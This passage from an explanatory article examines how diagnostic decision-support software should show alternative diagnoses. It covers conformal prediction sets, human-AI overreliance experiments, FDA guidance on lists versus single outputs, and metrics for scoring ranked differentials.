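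Class-specific coverage addresses this by using a separate cutoff for each disease. The developers calculate the embolism cutoff using only calibration patients who had an embolism. If that cutoff is 0.98, the set includes embolism whenever its probability is at least 0.02, so the breathless patient's doctor would see it. About 90% of future patients with an embolism would then have it in their sets, provided they resemble the calibration patients.

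Many patients without an embolism would also have it in their sets, so this method would lead to extra tests, as weighting by harm does. It also needs enough cases of each disease. Developers need at least nine calibration patients with an embolism for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted scores, and the software can guarantee that coverage only by showing embolism for every patient.

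Developers could combine the two approaches by accepting a 10% error rate for COPD but only 1% for embolism, so that the guarantee reflects the difference in harm.

### Experiments with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether a list of variable length helps people more than a fixed list of three. They recruited 450 lay people for a preregistered trial, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. One group worked alone, another saw the model's top three answers, and the third saw a conformal set, whose length varies. The researchers matched the two kinds of list for coverage, which is how often a list contains the correct answer, and told participants that rate. They didn't show the model's ranking of the answers or their probabilities.

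| Task | Possible answers | Model's first choice correct | Average length of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 |
| Types of named entity in a sentence | 10 | 91.1% | 1.82 |

On all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people shown a fixed list of three answers. On the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Conformal sets did not make people consistently faster.

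The trial can't show whether the conformal sets helped because they were shorter or because their length indicated how certain the model was. In an unplanned analysis, the advantage was greatest when the set contained a single answer, so much of the benefit may have come from cases where the screen showed no runner-up.

On the emotion and named-entity tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people were with any kind of help. On the object task, people with conformal sets did better than the model overall, but for kinds of object the model recognized poorly, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were alone. These participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn when to trust the sets. Doctors often get such feedback weeks later or not at all.

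Software can also forbid answers outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict system, which required people to choose from the set, with a lenient one that let them choose any answer. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about natural images. They were more accurate with the strict system, which suggests that people using the lenient one often chose answers outside the set when they should have chosen from it.

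A strict system, which makes doctors choose from its list of diagnoses, would be hard to defend in a clinic. If the list contained only pneumonia and heart failure, a doctor who knew about the patient's long flight and swollen calf could not choose pulmonary embolism. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies cases where a person would have been right alone but the set excludes the correct answer. It shows how to keep the frequency of these errors below a chosen limit, and reports a trade-off between limiting them and raising average accuracy.

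A conformal set gives doctors less information than calibrated probabilities do, even when they are free to ignore the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no well-defined best way for a decision maker to use such a set. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure would look the same whether their probabilities were 0.48 and 0.37 or, with a more permissive cutoff, 0.90 and 0.05, but a doctor weighing the harms of treatment might act differently in the two cases.

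### Starting from the clinician's own list

In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), the person first proposes a set of candidates. The software responds with its own set, and the two can continue for several rounds. The system limits two kinds of error: dropping a correct answer the person had proposed, and failing to supply a correct answer the person had missed.

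It does so by using separate cutoffs for answers the person proposed and answers she did not. Suppose the breathless patient's doctor proposes pneumonia and embolism, and the cutoffs are 0.98 for her proposals and 0.70 for everything else. Embolism stays in the set because its score of 0.97 is below 0.98, and heart failure joins it because its score of 0.63 is below 0.70. The set then contains both her foil and the model's runner-up.

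After each case, the software adjusts the cutoffs. For a cutoff τ, a target error rate ε and a step size η, the update is:

new τ = max[0, τ + η × (E − ε)]

E is 1 if the error occurred and 0 if it did not. An error raises the cutoff, so later sets include more answers, and each case without an error lowers it slightly. Over many cases, the error rate settles at or below its target, whatever the person does. But adjusting the cutoff requires the correct answer after every case, and many patients recover or leave without a confirmed diagnosis.

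The medical test used synthetic patient records and language models instead of real patients and doctors. GPT-4o-mini played the human and received the patient's demographic details and a few symptoms, while DeepSeek-Chat played the AI and received other findings. The simulated human abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the researchers allowed more errors of the first kind. This shows that the method can steer one language model with another, but it provides little evidence about clinicians.

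The real participants were 50 people recruited online, who counted shapes in cluttered images. They saw each image for one second, guessed a range of three numbers, and then revised the guess after seeing the AI's set. With one version of the system, people who started with the correct number in their range abandoned it in 35.3% of trials when the AI's set omitted it and in 5.1% when the set included it. With another version, people who had missed the correct number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's set included it and in 6.4% when it did not. Some of these differences may reflect harder images, on which both the person and the AI were more likely to be wrong, but they are still consistent with people treating an answer's absence from a list as evidence against it.

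### Order, wording and detail

Clinicians will probably assume a list runs from most to least probable. On the breathless patient's harm-weighted list, embolism would seem more likely than COPD, even though the model gives COPD four times the probability. Two short lists, one of likely diagnoses and one of dangerous diagnoses to exclude, would avoid this confusion. Alphabetical order would draw less attention to the first diagnosis, but unless probabilities were shown, it would also hide the difference between a diagnosis at 0.90 and one at 0.05.

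Numerical probabilities let a doctor weigh how likely a diagnosis is against its harm and the cost of a test, which is harder with words such as "possible" that two doctors may read differently. But a figure such as 0.37 may be too precise if retraining the model could reverse its top two diagnoses. Rounded frequencies are a compromise, such as about 1 in 2 for pneumonia, 1 in 3 for heart failure, 1 in 8 for COPD and 1 in 30 for embolism.

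Designers can also show alternative diagnoses without certainty scores, since Schoonderwoerd and colleagues treat the two as separate elements of a display. The clinician then needs another way to tell how likely each alternative is compared with the top prediction.

Showing information only on request keeps the first screen short. The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software similarly recommends that developers put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. But people may not ask for the rest, as happened in an experiment with evaluative AI, so it seems safer to require a click for the evidence behind each diagnosis than for a dangerous diagnosis itself. Software that shows alternatives only when its confidence in the first diagnosis is low could also keep a dangerous diagnosis out of view.

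### Lists and single answers in FDA guidance

Decision-support software falls outside device regulation in the United States only if it meets four legal conditions, including those on recommendations and independent review. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions in January 2026 and reissued the new version on January 29 with a minor correction. The FDA lists it as final, but such guidance is not legally binding.

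| Software output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, prioritized or not | Can count as recommendations | Can count as recommendations |
| Single specific diagnosis | Does not count as a recommendation | Does not count, but the agency does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Advice for time-critical decisions | Does not count as a recommendation | Fails the condition on independent review |

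According to FDA, the 2022 text also treated a risk probability for a specific disease as a specific output. On a strict reading, this left it unclear whether "pneumonia 0.48, heart failure 0.37" was a list of options or two risk scores. The 2026 text, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes a cardiovascular risk prediction among the single outputs that the agency may choose not to regulate. It still includes a warning about overreliance, but not the 2022 statement comparing single outputs with lists.

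In slides from March 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) describes one of the new examples, software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may show several diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable", so its output resembles a prediction set.

A prediction set with one entry doesn't establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. For the patient with four likely diagnoses, a cutoff of 0.70 leaves only pneumonia, although the other three have a combined probability of 0.66. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance does not define how developers should judge when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), points out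 that the FDA can also withdraw its policy of non-enforcement for a product or a whole category. Developers who show a list of options do not depend on that policy.

This gives developers a reason to add a second diagnosis whether or not it helps the clinician. The guidance sets no minimum probability for an entry, so "pneumonia 0.97, heart failure 0.01" technically counts as a list. But the software must not be intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement, and adding an alternative that no clinician would consider does little to meet that requirement.

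Software used to diagnose the breathless patient would probably be a medical device even if it showed a full list of diagnoses. He is in an emergency department, and the FDA thinks a professional making a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Analysing his chest X-ray would alone make the software a device, but using a radiologist's written report would not.

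In one example that Innolitics transcribed, a program lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Although the program offers several options and the decision is not urgent, the FDA classes it as a device, partly because the clinician has no information about the key variables that influenced its recommendations.

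## Whether seeing an alternative reduces overreliance

Showing the second-most-probable diagnosis could protect people from the model's mistakes even if it doesn't explain the first diagnosis. The argument is that people accept a first answer too readily, that seeing an alternative makes them compare the two, and that comparing them corrects more errors than it creates.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) connect this kind of display with a proposal by Wang and colleagues (2019) to explain several possible outcomes to reduce the biases that come from mental shortcuts.

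Any of the three steps can fail. Clinicians may already distrust the software, may see the alternative without seriously considering it, or may consider it and abandon a correct answer.

### Gains and losses in 100 cases

Suppose the model's first diagnosis is right in 70 of 100 cases, its second is right in 15, and neither is right in the other 15. Doctors who see only the first diagnosis and always accept it are right 70 times. Now suppose they see both, and switch to the second in 20% of the cases where it is right and in 5% of the cases where the first is right. They gain 3 correct diagnoses (20% of 15) and lose 3.5 (5% of 70), for a total of 69.5. They do slightly worse, even though they are four times as likely to switch when the second diagnosis is right as when the first is, because the first is right much more often.

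To break even, they would have to be 70/15, or about 4.7, times as likely to switch when the second diagnosis is right. If the probabilities are calibrated, the same calculation works for groups of similar patients:

| 100 cases | First right | Second right | Gained | Lost | Net change | Ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed cases | 70 | 15 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| Like the breathless patient | 48 | 37 | 7.4 | 2.4 | +5.0 | 1.3 |
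| Like the clear-cut patient | 90 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 18 |

With these switching rates, showing the alternative helps when the top two diagnoses are close in probability and does harm when the first is much more probable. Doctors who can see the probabilities would probably switch less often in clear-cut cases, which would reduce the harm.

Overreliance can fall even when accuracy does not improve. In the 15 mixed cases where neither diagnosis is right, a doctor who switches replaces one wrong answer with another. If doctors switch in 20% of those cases too, they reject 6 of the 30 wrong first diagnoses. Overreliance falls from 100% to 80%, but accuracy also falls, from 70% to 69.5%.

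The calculation also weights all errors equally. If the three corrected errors were missed pulmonary embolisms and the new errors only delayed treatment for mild infections, the display would still be worthwhile.

### How readily people accept the first answer

Premature closure can happen without software, but a program that displays only "pneumonia" could encourage it by giving the doctor a diagnosis before she has considered others.

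Much of the experimental evidence on showing alternatives comes from lay people recruited online. In the four studies discussed here, participants judged reviews, answered exam and general-knowledge questions, looked for deceptive behaviour in AI transcripts, or chose exercises for fictional people, and none made decisions about patients as a clinician.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) gives clear evidence for the first step of the argument. In this exercise study, 628 participants had to choose the best of seven exercises for people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The researchers designed the task to resemble a choice of treatment, where several goals and limits compete. Most participants received suggestions from a simulated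 AI that was right 71.4% of the time.

The suggestions raised overall accuracy from 31% to 56%. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions answered only 14% of tasks correctly, compared with 29% for people without AI on the same tasks. Many participants who followed a wrong suggestion would probably have done better alone.

People don't always accept what the software suggests, though. Bansal and colleagues had online crowd workers judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and unassisted workers 82%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, so they must have corrected some of its errors without seeing an argument for the other answer.

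That experiment gave people good reasons to be critical. They learned after every review whether they had been right, and they earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy exceeded 90%, which they could not achieve by copying the AI.

### How an alternative could change a doctor's judgement

Naming the other diagnoses gives the doctor something to check, and it may also make their combined probability harder to overlook. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia 0.48" might give little thought to the remaining 0.52, but might take it more seriously if the screen divided it among heart failure, COPD and pulmonary embolism.

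But if naming other diagnoses makes them seem more likely, a long list might lead her to underestimate the probability of pneumonia.

Her confidence might also depend on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose the model gives another patient a 0.48 probability of pneumonia and about 0.10 for each of five other diseases. Pneumonia is then nearly five times as probable as the second most probable disease, compared with 1.3 times for the breathless patient. A doctor who compares only the top two diseases would be much more confident in pneumonia for this patient, even though its probability is the same for both patients.

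An extra option can also make the decision harder. A doctor faced with two plausible diagnoses that need different treatments might delay both, or avoid the difficulty by choosing the diagnosis ranked first.

Research on advice offers a partial parallel. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) cites studies in which people decided more accurately after combining advice from several sources. Disagreement between advisers can also reduce blind trust in any one of them. But combining advice is particularly helpful when the advisers are independent, and a model's first and second diagnoses are not. A mark left by a scanner that distorts the model's scores may affect both diagnoses.

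### Whether people weigh the alternative

Lu and colleagues asked 428 crowd workers to judge 20 film reviews to find out how people use a second opinion. Everyone saw the answers of a model that judged 15 of the reviews correctly. Three groups also saw another worker's judgement of each review. The researchers chose these other workers because they agreed with the model often, about half the time, or rarely. In the experiment, their judgements matched the model's on 77%, 51% and 30% of reviews, respectively.

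Participants followed the model less often when the other worker disagreed with it, whether the model was right or wrong. Even when the other worker agreed with a wrong answer from the model, participants followed the model less often than people who saw no second opinion. If participants had only been comparing the two opinions on each review, agreement should have made them more likely to accept the model's answer.

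Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged the model's reliability by the overall level of agreement, without working out who was right about each review. If so, seeing a second opinion could reduce trust in the model generally without helping people recognize its errors.

In their next experiment, with 516 other people, the researchers again used human judgements as second opinions but told some participants that these came from another AI model. The stated source did not significantly change the second opinions' effects on reliance.

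Unlike these second opinions, a model's second-most-probable prediction always differs from its first. A doctor who sees both in every case therefore can't judge the model's reliability by how often they disagree. The model also ranks the second prediction lower, which gives the doctor a reason to discount it.

Xu and colleagues found signs of such discounting when they showed 46 lay people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with a short explanation. On logic puzzles and advanced science questions, when participants failed to choose a correct answer that the model had suggested, it was often the second suggestion. The researchers inferred that people may anchor on the first answer and discount the second. This evidence is only suggestive, because they read the questions afterwards and did not test the effect by changing the order of the answers.

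Reasons for the alternative may encourage people to consider it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some people saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and others also saw reasons for its second choice. For reviews, the software gave reasons by highlighting words that supported each answer. One book review began with praise and ended with criticism, and highlighting only the praise could have led people to stop reading too soon. A third version, adaptive explanation, gave reasons for both answers only when the AI was unsure.

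When the AI was unsure, people shown adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people shown reasons only for its first choice. This supports the idea that an argument for the alternative makes people less willing to accept the first answer, though they still have to work out whether that answer is wrong.

### Whether the corrections outnumber the new errors

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 participants on three tasks. They chose examples on which people and the AI had similar accuracy, so that each could correct some of the other's errors. In earlier studies, the AI had usually been much more accurate than people, and always following its advice would have been more accurate than people and the AI working together.

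| Task | Participants recruited | Items | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 566 | 50 | 84% |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 552 | 50 | 84% |
| Law school admission questions with four options | 508 | 20 | 65% |

After screening, each version of the display had about 100 participants. The basic version showed the AI's answer and its confidence. The others added reasons for one answer, for two answers, or for two only when confidence was low. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote the reasons, in at most two sentences per answer.

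Accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks between people who saw reasons for one answer and people who saw reasons for two. Adaptive explanations were not significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone, even when a researcher had chosen the highlighted passages in the reviews. Fewer participants found the explanations helpful than found the AI's assistance helpful in general, and particularly few found explanations of two answers helpful.

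On beer reviews and law school questions, giving people reasons for the AI's first choice made them less accurate when that choice was wrong. When it was right, people were more accurate with reasons for that choice alone than with reasons for its top two choices. These effects largely cancelled out in the overall averages.

These experiments don't directly test whether displaying the second-most-probable prediction is useful. Each review had only two possible answers, so participants already knew the alternative, and the display added only reasons for it. A doctor, by contrast, may not have thought of heart failure, so seeing its name alone could be useful to her.

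The law school display was closer to a list of diagnoses, but it scaled the confidence scores of the top two answers to add up to 100%. For the breathless patient, this scaling would show about 56% for pneumonia and 44% for heart failure, and hide the 15% probability that the model assigns to the other diagnoses.

The film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues also had only two possible answers, so people who rejected a wrong answer were always right. In the group whose second opinions agreed most often with the model, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by about 6. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these changes would make people less accurate overall. In 100 reviews, they would gain about 3 correct answers from the 25 that the model got wrong and lose about 4.6 from the 75 that it got right.

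At those rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the model were right in fewer than about 66% of cases. In the first experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the next, two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the model's answer.

### Results on difficult questions

A model's alternative answer should be more useful when its first answer is often wrong. Xu and colleagues selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and used 122 in the final comparison. The questions included logic puzzles, long reading passages, advanced science questions and transcripts in which an AI system might be acting deceptively.

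Without suggestions from the study, people answered 28.4% of the questions correctly. Those who saw the model's two answers got 38.3% right, and the model alone got 37.7%. The improvement depended on whether the model's own answer was right:

| Model's answer | Questions | People without the two suggestions | People with them | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
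| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. People improved mainly by adopting the model's correct answers, and there is no clear evidence that they became better at correcting its errors.

When the model was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestions 61% of the time. Of these answers, 22.0% were correct, presumably because the model's other suggestion was right. When participants rejected the suggestions, 28.9% of their answers were correct. Participants chose for themselves whether to follow the model, so the difference doesn't prove that following it caused the errors.

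The experiment can't isolate the effect of the second answer either, because no group saw only the first answer and its explanation. The 46 people who saw both answers might have done just as well with only the first. The questions were also very different from diagnoses, and participants could search the internet or consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

In these examples, suggestions seem to have helped when people could check them quickly. A suggested answer to a question about a long story could direct a reader to the passage she needed to check it. People did worse when checking was tedious and they could skip it by accepting a wrong suggestion. An alternative diagnosis may likewise be more useful if the doctor can check it with a quick examination than if she has to reread years of notes.

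### When the alternative is wrong too

An alternative can directly correct an error only if the alternative is right. Buçinca and colleagues compared several kinds of alternative, each with an explanation of why the AI's choice was better. One was a separate model's prediction of what people would choose, presented on screen as what "many people" would choose. Another was a random exercise. A third was the exercise the participant had chosen before seeing the AI's answer.

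After these tasks, participants answered five further questions without AI. The scores below are adjusted for how well they did before the experiment:

| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 32% |
| AI's choice, with reasons for it | 58% | 39% |
| AI's choice compared with a predicted human choice | 58% | 47% |
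| AI's choice compared with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| AI's choice compared with the participant's own | 59% | 43% |

None of the comparisons significantly reduced overreliance. For the predicted choice, the experiment's design offers a simple reason. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers made sure the predicted alternative was wrong too, and usually less suitable than the AI's choice. In terms of the 100 diagnoses, they tested people only on the 15 where neither answer was right, and left out the 15 where switching to the alternative would have corrected the error.

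The explanations also gave reasons for the AI's choice. For Natalie, the screen showed resistance training as the popular choice, followed by an explanation that Pilates, the AI's suggestion, would do more for her flexibility. A display that gives reasons against the alternative is probably more persuasive than a plain list of two options. This may be why overreliance remained high even among people who made their own choice first, a procedure that had reduced it in earlier research.

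Comparing the AI's choice with a predicted human choice did help people learn. When later tested without AI, people who had seen this comparison scored 47%, significantly higher than the 39% scored by people who had seen reasons only for the AI's choice. Their advantage over people who had seen a random alternative was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If doctors learned in the same way, a good comparison might reduce their errors with later patients even if it didn't help with the current one. But the test came immediately after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

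### Showing the alternative selectively

The calculation for 100 cases suggests showing the alternative mainly when the first answer is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues did this with their adaptive explanations. For the reviews, they set the confidence threshold so that half of the 50 came with reasons for both answers. The AI was wrong about 7 of those 25 reviews and only 1 of the other 25, which came with reasons for one answer.

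The threshold was therefore good at finding the AI's errors. For switching to improve accuracy, people in the uncertain half needed to be only about 2.6 times as likely to switch when the AI was wrong as when it was right (18/7), compared with 24 times in the confident half. Accuracy still did not improve significantly, which suggests that finding the uncertain cases is not enough and that people also need help deciding which answer is right.

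Sometimes a model's confidence is not a reliable guide to which cases are uncertain. On the questions about deceptive AI behaviour, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Software that used such scores to decide when to show an alternative would often show it at the wrong time.

Designers could instead let people ask for the alternative. In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues gave some of 336 crowd workers a button that revealed another worker's judgement. Only 34% to 39% of those who had the button ever used it. They used it slightly more often when the model was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant.

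Among all participants, having the button increased underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance. Overreliance was lower among the 31 people who used the button and whose second opinions usually agreed with the model, at 47% compared with 61% for similar people without the button. Their underreliance was not significantly higher, and their accuracy was not significantly different (73% against 69%).

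The researchers matched the two groups on characteristics such as age and education, but people who ask for another opinion may also be more careful in ways the matching missed. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the model, people who requested them underrelied on the model significantly more, and their accuracy did not change significantly. A request button for the runner-up might also increase underreliance, because the runner-up always differs from the first diagnosis.

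## How these displays are measured

Researchers can evaluate a display of the runner-up at four points, and a good result at one doesn't guarantee a good result at the others:

| What researchers measure | The question for the breathless patient |
|---|---|
| Quality of the list | Are pneumonia and heart failure the diagnoses a doctor should consider? |
| Truth to the model | Did heart failure have the second-highest score, and did the stated reasons produce that order? |
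| The user's response | Does the doctor decide better after seeing heart failure? |
| Effect on care | Does the patient get the right treatment sooner? |

### Scoring a list against one correct diagnosis

The most common measure of a list is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. It is not very informative when there are few possible diagnoses. Software that ranks four possible diagnoses at random has an expected top-three accuracy of 75%. A fixed list can score even higher. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have a pulmonary embolism and the rest have pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Software that shows those three common diagnoses for every patient, regardless of their findings, reaches 97%.

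Mean reciprocal rank also accounts for position. A case scores 1 if the correct diagnosis comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, or 0 if it is missing. The measure is the average score over all cases. Random ordering of four diagnoses that include the correct one gives an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52. Moving the correct diagnosis from second to first place adds 0.50 to a case's score, while moving it from fourth to third adds only 0.08.

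When the first diagnosis is correct, neither measure depends on the second. A list with heart failure under pneumonia gets the same score as one with a disease of newborn babies there. A more direct measure of the runner-up is how often it is right when the first diagnosis is wrong:

(top-two accuracy − top-one accuracy) / (1 − top-one accuracy)

If the first diagnosis is right in 70 of 100 cases and the second in 15, the second is right in 15 of the 30 cases where the first is wrong, or 50%. Random ordering of four diagnoses would give 33%.

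### What ten cases can settle

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnostic system for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs on a laptop without an internet connection. They tested it on ten cases, and it ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight and among the first three in all ten.

The 95% confidence interval for eight correct first choices out of ten is 49.0% to 94.3%. For the perfect top-three result it is 72.2% to 100%, and a system with a true top-three accuracy of 80% would get all ten cases right about 11% of the time. The developers attribute the increase from seven to eight correct first choices to more varied training data. But if two systems each solved 75% of cases in the long run and their errors were independent, their scores would differ by at least one case in about 80% of ten-case tests.

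Walusimbi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that the test cases came from the same templates as most of the training data. More cases from those templates would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how the system handles real patients. For comparison, they cite a test of eight symptom-checking apps on 200 written cases, in which the best app had a top-three accuracy of 70.5%. With 200 cases, the interval around that figure is roughly 64% to 77%.

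### Expert ratings of whole lists

Top-k accuracy counts "viral pneumonia" as wrong when the patient has bacterial pneumonia, whereas the Bond/Graber scale gives partial credit. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing on it is close. The scale ignores rank, so a list scores 5 whether the exact diagnosis is first or tenth. Averages can also mislead. Four lists that score 5 and one that scores 0 have the same mean as five lists that score 4, but one patient in the first group got no useful suggestion.

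Experts can also rate whether the entries fit the findings (appropriateness) and whether anything important is missing (completeness). As a list grows, it tends to become more complete but less appropriate. Adding pulmonary embolism to the breathless patient's list makes it more complete, while adding ten rare lung diseases makes it less appropriate. A single overall score would not show which of the two had changed.

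Another method is to ask clinicians which list they prefer. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, did this for Google's experimental symptom checker, which interviews people by chat. In 517 cases, a clinician ranked three lists without knowing who had written them. One came from the software and two from clinicians who had read the same conversation. The software's list came first in more than half of the cases, compared with the one third expected by chance.

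The raters also judged whether the diagnosis each participant reported receiving was among the first five entries, and the software did better on this measure too. The preference rating measures how convincing a list is to someone who doesn't know the answer, so raters can prefer a well-chosen but wrong differential. The accuracy rating depends on the reported diagnosis, which participants could have misremembered or their doctors could have got wrong.

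### When experts disagree about the answer

Many test cases have no confirmed diagnosis, so researchers ask several experts and treat the most common answer as correct. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can hide disagreement among the experts, using photographs of skin conditions with 419 possible diagnoses.

Six dermatologists each ranked possible diagnoses for one photograph, some with ties. A common way to combine such rankings gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third. If tied conditions each get the full points for their rank, melanoma gets 3.33 points and haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 3.5. Standard evaluation would then count haemangioma as the correct answer and ignore melanoma.

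Two classifiers each gave three diagnoses for this photograph. Both included haemangioma, so both would count as correct, but only one included melanoma. Stutz and colleagues instead generate many sets of weights for the conditions, each consistent with the dermatologists' lists, and count how often the highest-weighted condition is among a classifier's three diagnoses. The classifier that omitted melanoma scored 0.70, and the other scored 1.00.

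Average overlap measures how closely two whole lists agree. Suppose software lists pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and the experts' combined list is pneumonia, embolism and heart failure. The lists share the first entry, one of the first two, and two of the first three. The average of 1, 0.50 and 0.67 is 0.72. Set accuracy, a stricter measure, requires the same diagnoses on both lists and would give 0.

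Across the whole test set, the classifiers did far worse on set accuracy than on ordinary top-three accuracy, because they performed poorly on the conditions that experts were likely to rank second or third. The classifiers also ranked differently on the two measures. A developer who chooses a model by ordinary accuracy may therefore pick one with worse alternatives, which matters if the software displays them.

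The adjusted scores depend on how much researchers trust the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues had no good way to estimate this trust, so they varied it. The method also cannot fully separate disagreement caused by an uninformative photograph from disagreement caused by mistakes.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that collapsing experts' opinions into one label rewards overconfidence. Suppose three of five experts diagnose pneumonia and two diagnose heart failure. One model gives the two diseases probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. If pneumonia is treated as the only correct answer, their Brier scores (lower is better), summed over both diseases, are 0.32 and 0.005, so the second model looks much better. Averaging the scores against each expert's diagnosis gives 0.48 and 0.73, so the first model is better.

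*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports that prediction sets of skin conditions, when calibrated on a single voted label per case, covered on average only 62% of the weight of expert opinion.

Disagreement can also make a weak system look as good as an expert. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, reports top-three accuracy separately by how far a panel of three dermatologists agreed. These are the results for patients from clinics:

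| Panel's agreement | AI | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| None agreed | 63.0% | 61.6% |

The AI was about ten percentage points behind on the clearest cases and level on the rest. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this pattern with a simple model in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. If three of five doctors choose the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, another doctor with similar training has about a 60% chance of matching it, and a coin toss has a 50% chance. If nine of ten choose it, the doctor's chance rises to about 90%, while the coin toss stays at 50%. Only cases with high agreement can therefore clearly distinguish an expert from random guessing.

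Five radiologists labelled a set of chest X-rays. Three other radiologists matched the majority label on about 95% of findings when the five agreed almost completely, and on about 63% when only three of the five agreed. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. For ranked lists, researchers should also keep each expert's full differential and, where possible, follow patients until the diagnosis is confirmed.

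### Whether the display reflects the model

A model's list of possible diagnoses can match every expert's list without helping a doctor understand how the model works. Researchers can compare a chatbot's list with its lists from repeated runs on the same case, and test its stated reasons by editing the case and checking whether its answer changes. They can also test how well users understand the model by asking them to predict what it will do next.

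For example, researchers could show doctors the scanner-mark model's output and ask which diagnosis the model would rank first if staff repeated the X-ray on another scanner. Doctors who saw only "pneumonia 0.48, heart failure 0.37" would have no basis for an answer. If doctors who see the runner-up predict the model's behaviour on altered cases no better than doctors who see only the first diagnosis, the runner-up explains little, even if it improves their decisions.

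### Beneficial and harmful switches

To see how the runner-up affects a decision, researchers can show a doctor the first diagnosis, record her answer, reveal the runner-up and record her answer again. A change from a wrong diagnosis to the right one is a beneficial switch, and a change from the right one to a wrong one is a harmful switch. For a doctor who starts by accepting the first diagnosis, the possibilities are:

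| Model's output | She keeps the first diagnosis | She switches to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | Correct | Harmful switch |
| Runner-up right | Missed correction | Beneficial switch |
| Both wrong | Still wrong | Still wrong |

Overall accuracy shows only the difference between beneficial and harmful switches. A display that causes no switches produces the same accuracy as one that causes seven of each, though with the second display seven patients are better off and seven are worse off.

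Beneficial and harmful switches also need separate denominators. Suppose the first diagnosis is right in 70 of 100 cases, and doctors make five beneficial and five harmful switches. They correct 5 of the 30 wrong diagnoses (17%) and abandon 5 of the 70 right ones (7%). They are therefore more than twice as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to abandon a right one, although the equal counts make their switching look random.

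To study model errors, experimenters often include more of them than a clinic would see. If the first diagnosis were wrong in half of the cases, the same switching rates would produce about 8.3 beneficial switches and 3.6 harmful ones per 100 cases. The display would seem to add nearly five correct diagnoses, although it adds none at the original error rate. Readers can recalculate the effect for their own hospital only if a study reports the switching rates separately for right and wrong first predictions.

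### Satisfaction is a separate result

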